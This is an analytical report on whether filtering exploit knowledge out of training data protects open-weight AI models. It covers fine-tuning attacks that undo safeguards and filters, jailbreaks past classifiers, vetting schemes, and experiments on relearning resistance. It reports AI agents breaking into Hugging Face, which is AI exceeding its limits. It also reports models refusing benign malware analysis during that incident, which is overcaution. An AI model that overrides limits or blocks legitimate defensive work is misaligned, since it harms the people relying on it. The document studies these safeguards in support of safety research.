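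In August 2025, Microsoft stopped sharing proof-of-concept exploit code with companies in countries that require them to report vulnerabilities to the government (Paganini, 2025, *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*). The Washington think tank FDD (2025) says the change ends Chinese partners' access to technical information about flaws that hackers are not yet exploiting. These companies would instead receive a general written description when the patch is released, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here*.

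Microsoft now has several levels of access. Companies under mandatory reporting laws receive general information, without PoC code, six hours before the patches. Other new partners get guidance 24 hours ahead, and experienced ones get it five days ahead. Companies that sell penetration-testing tools or exploit frameworks cannot join.

Microsoft can do this because it has the information first and knows who receives it. It also doesn't have to decide whether each technique is novel, because the restriction ends when it releases the patch. After that, an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program. Mythos Preview built working Windows exploits from little more than that comparison.

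## Does a filter matter more when the model's weights are public?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't cut off access the way Microsoft can stop sending exploit code to a partner it no longer trusts. Everyone who downloaded the model keeps a copy. For this reason, people who defend pretraining filters usually have open-weight models in mind.

A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for attacks, block requests and ban users. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it releases the weights. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still has some effect, but anyone with the weights can often reverse it easily. Methods for removing knowledge from a trained model are not much harder to reverse. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Open-Weight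 AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated some of the best methods.

Tse and colleagues work for Concordia AI, which specialises in AI safety, and Z.AI (Zhipu AI), the developer of GLM-5.3. They call curating training data the leading candidate for a lasting safeguard, because nobody can reactivate an ability that a model never learned. An attacker may still be able to teach the model that ability, so the filter's value depends on how hard that is.

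### How hard was the biology filter to undo?

The best-known measurement comes from *Deep Ignorance*. The researchers attacked their own filtered models by fine-tuning them on 24,453 documents about subjects related to biological threats, going through the set twice. This took 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps, each of which updates the weights on a small batch of text. Attackers could usually undo earlier safeguards within several hundred steps. The filtered models gained some knowledge from the attack but still had much less than the unfiltered model at the end. *Deep Ignorance* describes this as more than ten times the resistance of the best methods applied after training.

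Companies often fine-tune open-weight models on their own documents, which can also remove safeguards by accident. When the team fine-tuned its models on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking soon stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on biological threats did not change.

The attack took little compute in absolute terms, about 17 hours on two high-end Nvidia chips. It used 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the number used to train the model originally. The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many, since someone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more with little extra effort.

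Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute that filtering provides even this much resistance. They rewrote some of the same models' weights in a way that leaves a model's answers unchanged but affects how fast it learns. After this change, which takes little compute, the filtered model learned the attacker's practice questions about as well as the unfiltered one. A similar change to the unfiltered model made it learn more slowly than the original filtered model. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance. That goes further than their evidence, because their attacks lasted only 293 steps and they ran each one three times. But the result does show that a filtered model's slow learning at the start of an attack may have little to do with the information missing from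 its training data.

The evidence that filtering withstands fine-tuning is also narrower than it looks. Tse and colleagues cite three studies for the claim that filtered models strongly resist fine-tuning. One is *Deep Ignorance*. The second, Anthropic's experiment on weapons text, left the effect of later fine-tuning open. The third filtered toxic and other harmful text, but when the *Deep Ignorance* team attacked models from that study, the filtered ones were not consistently harder to fine-tune than the unfiltered ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends data curation for open-weight models, and it too cites the tenfold result from biology.

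*Deep Ignorance* suggests that filters work on precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small set of documents, and not on tendencies such as rudeness, which it can pick up almost anywhere. Writing exploits depends partly on precise knowledge, such as the details of a particular flaw, and partly on skills such as debugging, which a model can learn from nearly any code.

### Would an attacker run short of training data?

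*Deep Ignorance* concedes that the attack takes little computation, but argues that good training data may be the attacker's main obstacle. The documents used in the attack came from WMDP, a collection of texts and tests on hazardous knowledge that its makers reported spending over $200,000 to build. The paper infers that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and a good deal of expert help to assemble something similar, and perhaps more for material that is truly dangerous.

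This is a reasonable argument about biology, although the $200,000 also paid for tests, which an attacker doesn't need. It is much weaker for public exploits, because other people have already collected the text and put it online for free. *PRIMUS* (Yu, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a free collection that the security company Trend Micro built for training language models. It includes 559,054 entries on vulnerabilities, totaling 98 million tokens, and another 2.57 billion tokens of security text from the web. The web text alone is more than eight times the amount used in the *Deep Ignorance* attack. At the speed of that attack, training a model of the same size on the whole collection once would take less than a week on the same two chips.

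Training on Primus raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's combined score on security tests by 15.88%. But those tests measured knowledge, and Primus is mostly descriptions, news and reports on attackers, not exploit code. Its average vulnerability entry is only 175 tokens long, and one cleaning rule drops lines that mention JavaScript. An attacker who wanted exploits would use Exploit-DB and Metasploit. These are also free, but the Cisco researchers who trained a model on Exploit-DB found the code so incomplete that they had a stronger model rewrite it. Most of the work in using exploits as training data is therefore cleaning them up, and a model can do much of it.

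However, training the model on more text may not help an attacker much. When OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible, Wallace and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, was "minimally effective" for cybersecurity. They had the model practise on hacking challenges instead. Even then, they report, it performed worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its threshold for high risk. But gpt-oss's training data probably already included plenty of exploits, so this result doesn't show how much a filtered model would gain from training on them for the first time.

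If a model can learn to write exploits by reading a modest number of them, an attacker can easily reverse the filter by fine-tuning the model on public exploits. If it learns mainly by practising, the filter removed little of the skill. The filter would last only if the skill came from reading exploits throughout pretraining and later fine-tuning could not replace that. Nobody has tested this, and it would be the most useful thing for advocates of open-weight filtering to establish.

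### Can a developer make relearning slower?

A developer could also train a model to be bad at the forbidden subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) did this in *DETER*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the documents most related to medicine from the training data, up to a fifth of all the text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed documents for one step that adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text.

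They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers and counted the tokens it needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model could.

| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | DETER | DETER compared with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million | 3 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million | 4 times |
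| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million | 14 times |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million | 20 times |

The advantage grew with model size, which is encouraging because most safeguards for open-weight models have to work on much larger models than these. The largest suppressed model was only slightly worse at biology and general subjects than the model with filtering alone.

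But the attacker succeeded every time, and 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the tokens used to pretrain that model. The vulnerability entries in Primus contain about 47 times as much text. Filtering alone failed after 100,000 tokens here, while the biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* still had a clear effect after 305 million. The test may explain part of this difference, because a model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up how they are written, without learning much medicine. On medical exam questions, the suppressed models still scored below the filtered ones when the attack ended.

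Glarou and Jaggi caution that their results may not extend to larger models, other subjects or abilities that are actually hazardous. Exploits would be a difficult case because they look so much like ordinary code. When a classifier wrongly flags a document, an ordinary filter only deletes it, but DETER may train the model against it, so a developer could easily end up training a model to be bad at programming.

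### Which attackers would it stop?

Even a durable filter would affect some attackers far more than others. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that developers deciding whether to release weights may need to study attackers' aims, strategies and limits as well as the model's abilities.

The filter would hinder novices working offline the most. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove a model's safeguards, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) adds that some actors may not be able to fine-tune a language model at all. But they may not need to do this work themselves. Tse and colleagues describe how a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered version for ordinary users to download.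 Somebody could similarly undo a filter by training the model on exploits and uploading the result. The filter would then offer no protection against novices who found that copy.

There may also be few such novices. Tse and colleagues say that running the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise. A beginner with a home computer would have to use a smaller, weaker model or rent a machine over the internet to run a large one. Someone who can do that can also search online for exploits.

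A criminal group with a competent programmer could do its own fine-tuning. This might take some rented hardware and a few days' work, but the group would need to do it only once per model and could then attack as many targets as it liked. It could also skip the fine-tuning and give the model a saved copy of Exploit-DB to read, which would work even if fine-tuning could never undo the filter.

A filter would hardly hinder a state. Tse and colleagues' top category of attacker has private data, expertise and computing power comparable to the developer's. A state agency of this kind can find its own zero-days and train a model on exploits that were never public.

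The filter looks most useful against a model that acts on its own offline. Nobody is there to give it exploits, it can't search for them, and it probably lacks the hardware to retrain itself. A filter might have kept GPT-6 Astra from memorizing an old V8 flaw. But Astra also found two zero-days, so a capable model can do without remembered exploits if it has software to examine.

This is the strongest use of the filter, but it isn't a reason to apply it to open-weight models in particular, because the filter would limit a closed model in the same way. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks that releasing weights makes worse, because they see no substantial evidence that it belongs there.

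### When another model is a download away

Attackers can also avoid a filter by choosing a different model. In July 2026, UK AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at cyberattacks as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The open models were cheaper too. One run at the institute's simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek.

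Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, overtook both within weeks. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, and took over the simulated network in one of ten attempts. It did not achieve full control in any of the 41 V8 tasks, while the best closed models did so in about 20. Its safeguards did not block its attempts. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot has since released the weights. Z.AI has also released the weights of GLM-5.3, which can build complete exploits.

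These open-weight models can attack software, whether or not their developers filtered the training data. Attackers who found a filtered model of similar ability unhelpful could therefore download one of these instead.

When the American AI company Thinking Machines released its Inkling models, it concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk, partly because people could already download models that were at least as strong. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that the company trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and found that they were still comparable to existing open-weight models on cyber tasks. If the company is right, filtering exploits out of Inkling's training data would have prevented almost no attacks.

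A shared norm of filtering would change this calculation, but only for future models. If every developer began filtering tomorrow, attackers would still have Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The norm would start to matter when filtered models became clearly better at attacks than the best unfiltered model already released. Few companies can train models that good, so an agreement is conceivable, but the norm would stop mattering if one of them released an equally good unfiltered model.

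Exemptions would also be a problem. Tse and colleagues recommend lighter measures for open-weight models that are well below the closed frontier. This is sensible for most risks because it spares small developers a lot of work. But exempting these models from a filtering norm could leave attackers with an unfiltered model only a year or so behind the best. Tse and colleagues do want developers to review their release thresholds periodically as models improve.

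Public weights would at least make the norm easier to enforce. Outsiders usually can't inspect the training data, but they can download the model, train away its refusals and question it offline about well-known exploits. With a closed model, they would have trouble telling whether it lacked the knowledge or was refusing to share it.

Such a norm would have little public practice to build on. OpenAI says in its *gpt-oss* model card that it filtered harmful content out of the training data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. Those filters were not designed for exploits. Thinking Machines calls using data curation to reduce dangerous abilities an active research question and does not report filtering cyber material out of Inkling's data. The framework Z.AI helped write recommends filtering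 hazardous content but does not state whether the company does so for its GLM models.

Other developers may filter exploits without announcing it. *Deep Ignorance* found that the leading developers who mentioned filtering did not say precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it worked. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, one of the researchers behind the study, told Fortune in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining, to protect their competitive position and because they worry about copyright claims. A company that filters in secret may make its own model safer, but it gives competitors no reason to do the same.

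## What do developers do about public exploit knowledge, and what does it cost defenders?

In October 2026, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, and said it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training because it planned to publish the weights. It also reported the score of a version trained with that data. No other leading developer has published anything as close to a test of filtering out exploits.

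Besides removing documents from the training data, a developer can leave hacking out of the tasks the model practices during training, block dangerous answers, or reserve some abilities for vetted users. Removing documents or practice tasks makes the model weaker for everybody. Blocking and vetting leave the ability in the model, so the developer can still give defenders access to it.

### Moonshot's two versions

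Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot saw the model's ability to find and exploit flaws rise steadily as training continued after pretraining. The company traced the rise to security content in the text used for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept its general coding tasks. Maier says nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose, although its reinforcement learning had included security tasks.

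Moonshot then tested both versions on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with standard protections turned on. An agent received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to run its own code on the target. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's scores for the older K3 and for a rival open-weight model.

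| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data removed (the released version) | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data kept | 90.5% |

Removing the security data doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19.0%, but the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. The extra training raised the score by 57.2 points with the security data and by 47.7 points without it, so about five sixths of the improvement came from other material. The difference may be larger with one attempt per task instead of three. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the model would score about 54% on a single attempt with the security data and 43% without it.

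Moonshot removed documents and practice tasks together, so this result doesn't show what public exploits contribute on their own. The model also presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about exploits in pretraining, because Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a post-trained version of K3. A filter applied from the start might have removed more. On the other hand, a search tool might have narrowed the gap, and Maier doesn't mention whether the agents had one.

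Filtering Kimi is less valuable because attackers can download DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scores higher than the filtered version. If an attacker who could no longer get the Kimi version that scored 90.5% switched to V4.1-Flash, their success rate on these tasks would fall by 4.8 points, about half of the 9.5-point gap between the two Kimi versions.

Moonshot had a more limited aim than preventing attacks. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) quotes a company statement saying it tries not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, Moonshot justified releasing K3.1 Pro by saying that the model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. That baseline is generous because closed models come with blocks and account bans, while anyone who downloads K3.1 Pro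 can use it without either.

A comment in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a forum thread started by one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, suggests that one could plausibly accuse Moonshot of "safetywashing", or exaggerating its safety work, because the results look weak and the headlines didn't mention this. The results are modest, but this criticism is possible only because Moonshot published the comparison.

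### What other developers say about training

Ben-Moshe's 2023 paper *On excluding dangerous information from training* proposed filtering, and called on AI companies to adopt it and on researchers to build a standard tool that every developer could use. Companies have since adopted filtering, but mostly for subjects other than exploits. *Beyond Data Filtering* names OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among the developers that filter pretraining data, and the filters they have described in any detail target text about weapons, as in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. No major developer appears to have reported filtering exploits out of a model's original pretraining data.

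The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, says that methods for limiting what a model knows or can do are largely experimental and not widely used against cyber risks. One of its examples is "false learning", in which a developer trains a model on plausible but invented information. Using this method to hide exploits would be dangerous, because a defender might act on the false answers.

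The safety rules of the Forum's members may partly explain why they haven't made public exploits a priority. According to the Forum, nearly every company treats a model's discovery of zero-day exploits as a major warning sign. Most also have a threshold for models that let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or that complete whole attacks alone. Public exploits are relevant to the threshold for novices, but a model that finds zero-days can produce exploits that aren't in Metasploit.

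When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training. It did not disclose whether this meant removing documents, leaving out practice tasks or making the model unlearn something, and it gave no score for a version without the change. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of the model's system card, Zvi judged its cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, although the newer model was better at programming in general. The efforts may have prevented an improvement in cyber skills, or they may have had no effect. A comparison like Moonshot's would have helped to settle this.

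Anthropic has been clearer about later models, saying that Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 had no targeted cyber training. Leaving out this training seems to hurt defenders relatively little. Opus 5 finds flaws almost as often as Mythos 5 but turns far fewer of them into exploits, and a company that wants to fix its own software mostly needs to find the flaws.

Zhipu AI made the opposite choice. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company specifically trained GLM-5.3 in this area, then delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Users can remove most safeguards from a downloaded model, so this work probably did less to prevent misuse than leaving out the training would have.

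### How Anthropic decides what to block

Anthropic relies mainly on classifiers that check requests and answers while people use a model. When it restored access to Claude Fable 5, it published four categories of use for these classifiers.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, evading detection, extracting stolen data | Block everything |
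| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but still block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure coding, investigating attacks, analysing malware, questions about historical vulnerabilities, textbook security practice | Allow, apart from mistakes |

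Searching for a flaw falls into one of the two dual-use categories, depending on what the user could do without Fable 5. If other models can find the flaw, Anthropic thinks it is better for Fable 5 to find it too, so that somebody can fix it. If only Fable 5 can find it, the model would give an attacker something new, so Anthropic tries to block the search, which it calls "high-uplift" vulnerability finding. The same reasoning supports allowing questions about old vulnerabilities, since anyone can read about them elsewhere.

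Anthropic doesn't apply this reasoning to exploits. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to stop the model from writing an exploit even for a flaw that has had a Metasploit module for years. This fits the evidence on uplift, because people can easily look up a well-known flaw without a model, and models seem to help most with repairing an exploit and adapting it to a target. A document filter would struggle to separate information about a flaw from help with exploiting it, because a page about an old flaw often contains both its history and working code.

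The classifiers also block some harmless requests by design. Anthropic adds a "safety margin", so a request has to look clearly safe to get through. It made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models to catch more harmful requests, and the classifiers wrongly blocked more harmless ones as a result.

Anthropic can change that balance later. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs*, Anthropic began to allow searches for flaws in source code with Opus 5 and expected about 85% fewer interventions than with Fable 5. Opus 5 still blocks penetration testing, writing exploits and searching compiled programs for flaws. Allowing searches of source code but not compiled programs is a sensible compromise, because companies have the source code of their own software and outsiders often have only the compiled version. It works less well for open-source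 software, because outsiders have the source code too.

### One request at three levels of access

These blocks most affect penetration testers and others whose legitimate work looks like an attack. Anthropic lets companies and researchers apply to its Cyber Verification Program for a version of Opus 5 with fewer restrictions. OpenAI has a similar scheme, which its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates with React2Shell.

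In the example, a user asks for a working exploit for React2Shell, with documentation. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses, but offers to write rules for detecting attacks or a program that checks for vulnerable versions. For a user approved under Trusted Access for Cyber, the same model builds a vulnerable test server and an exploit that works on it, but declines a request to try the exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offers to a smaller group under stricter checks, writes a program for attacking the live site but runs it only on the local test server.

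OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5, and did not intend it to be much more capable. The three levels therefore differ mostly in what they allow. A document filter would have made little difference here, because the request included links to the CVE entry and React's advisory. The block stopped ordinary users from getting an exploit that the model could have built from those pages, although a determined user might get past the block with a jailbreak.

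OpenAI's scheme covers most defensive work, including malware analysis and checking whether a patch works. Even approved users can't use it to steal passwords or attack other people's systems. A criminal who took over an approved account would get around the vetting, so OpenAI requires strong protection against phishing, in which attackers trick people into revealing their login details.

Vetting delays defenders, who have to apply and wait for approval. A company may not know that it needs access until it is under attack, and somebody who works alone may find it harder than a large company to prove that the work is legitimate. OpenAI calls the process straightforward and expects to widen access as its checks improve. It also gives some maintainers of important open-source projects conditional access to a separate security tool.

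### Refusals during an attack

Hugging Face had this problem in July 2026, while responding to the break-in by AI agents that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) says OpenAI was testing. Hugging Face's security team first asked leading AI models for help, but Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the models' safeguards blocked requests to analyse the malware and investigate the attack.

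The team turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on the company's own machines to examine more than 17,000 log entries left by the attackers. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that defenders can't have their tools refusing to look at malicious code during an attack. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," Delangue said (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Forlini notes that Delangue runs a business built around open models and has opposed restrictions on them before.

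The refusals still hindered Hugging Face's defensive work. Anthropic classes both investigating attacks and analysing malware as benign, and OpenAI's scheme for vetted users covers malware analysis. Hugging Face didn't name the American model that refused, so it is unclear whose rules applied. But the company complained that such models can't tell a person responding to an attack from an attacker, and a developer's classifiers can fail to follow its written rules even when those rules are sensible. When a reporter asked OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, whether it was concerning that Hugging Face had needed a Chinese model, he did not answer directly but said that putting these tools in defenders' hands was very important, according to Fortune (2026).

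David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, cited the case as evidence that American models should have fewer restrictions. The case supports the more modest conclusion that developers should approve defenders in advance and fix classifiers that block the wrong people. Both measures are possible because the model that refused still had the knowledge Hugging Face needed.

A model trained without exploits and run without blocks would have processed the logs but might have analyzed them less well. Hugging Face could get around the refusals by switching to an open-weight model, but switching would not have gotten around filtering if every developer of open-weight models had also filtered out exploits.

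Defenders also have a good reason to work offline, where a filter has the most effect. The Stack reports that because Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 itself, the attackers' data and the passwords in it never left the company's systems. A filtered model run this way could search the web only if the company gave it a connection, and each search might reveal something about the attack. The company could instead keep a local copy of Exploit-DB, as a prepared attacker could.

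Even if a model can search, filtering might hurt some defenders more than attackers. An attacker chooses an exploit and can look it up by name, but a defender reading logs may see only a strange line of text that is hard to search for, and need the model to recognise which attack produced it. This harm is probably small for famous exploits, because ordinary security tools already detect many of them. It could be larger for obscure public exploits, though nobody seems to have measured it.

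### Would a filtered model write worse code?

Most people who use AI to write software never ask it about exploits, but filtering its training data could still harm them if it made the AI's code less secure. The discussion under Ben-Moshe's proposal didn't settle whether an AI developer could remove the details of particular attacks without also removing the knowledge programmers need to avoid them.

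Moonshot removed security data from the later stages of K3.1 Pro's training, and the released model is evidently still one of the best at coding. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Maier gives no coding score for the version that kept the data, so the removal may have lowered K3.1 Pro's score by a few points.

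A high coding score also doesn't show that the code is safe, because a program can pass all its tests and still let an attacker in. To settle the argument under Ben-Moshe's post, a developer would need to give both versions of the model the same ordinary programming tasks and count the vulnerabilities in the code they write. The developer should also have both versions review code that contains known kinds of flaws, because a model could write safe code and still miss flaws in other people's code.

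Moonshot's removal also weakens one of its arguments for open weights. The company says publishing weights helps organisations inspect their software, including old systems that receive little attention. Its internal test measured both finding and exploiting flaws, so the released model may be worse at finding them than the one Moonshot kept. Moonshot could offer the stronger version to vetted defenders through its own servers, but they would have to send Moonshot their code.

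### One training run, two models

*Beyond Data Filtering* describes knowledge localisation, which produces a public model and a trusted one from a single training run. This approach could spare vetted defenders some of the drawbacks of a filter. Researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme published the paper in December 2025, and call their version of the method Selective Gradient Masking.

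Before training, the developer reserves a small share of the weights in every layer of the model for the sensitive subject. The training program then handles three kinds of text differently:

- Text labelled as sensitive changes only the reserved weights.
- Text labelled as harmless passes through the model with the reserved weights switched off, so the model learns to work without them.
- Text with no clear label trains the whole model in the normal way.

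At the end, the developer keeps one complete copy for trusted users and sets the reserved weights to zero in the public copy.

The method's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. With an ordinary filter, the model learns in full from any document the classifier misses. With localisation, the labelled documents concentrate the subject in the reserved weights, and similar unlabelled documents then tend to change those same weights.

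The researchers first tested this on a 64-million-parameter model trained on simple stories in English and Spanish. They treated Spanish as the sensitive subject and left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had read about 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Leakage was also lower in larger models. This tolerance for missing labels would be valuable for exploits, which a classifier could easily confuse with ordinary code.

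A second experiment used a model with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia, to test the removal of biology knowledge. At any given level of general knowledge, the model had less knowledge of biology than models trained on filtered data. The method reduced the efficiency of training on general knowledge by about 6%.

The researchers then fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology articles as well as an unfiltered model did. The localised model needed 92 million tokens of biology, as did a model whose filter had also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. A model with only the biology articles removed needed 85 million, and one treated with a leading unlearning method needed only 13 million. Biology made up about 137 million tokens of the original training data, so an attacker would have to supply about two thirds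 as much text as the developer had set apart. Needing that much text would be a serious obstacle if it were scarce, but in cybersecurity the free Primus collection contains 98 million tokens of vulnerability entries alone.

These models are tiny by current standards. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 11,000 times as many as the Wikipedia model, and uses a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the model processes each token. The researchers didn't test that design. Because models this small can't do anything dangerous enough to test, they measured how well the models predicted text instead. Their experiments also left out reinforcement learning, but Moonshot traced part of its model's hacking skill to practice tasks.

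Strict separation also limited the complete copy's performance, but the researchers see a reason to prefer localisation to adding the missing material later. Some evidence suggests that models learn a subject better during pretraining than through fine-tuning.

An attacker with a search engine could find most of the exploit knowledge missing from the public copy, just as with a filtered model. Vetted defenders could use the complete copy on the developer's servers, but Hugging Face wanted to run a model on its own machines. The developer would have to give Hugging Face the complete weights for that, and a single leak would make them available to everyone.
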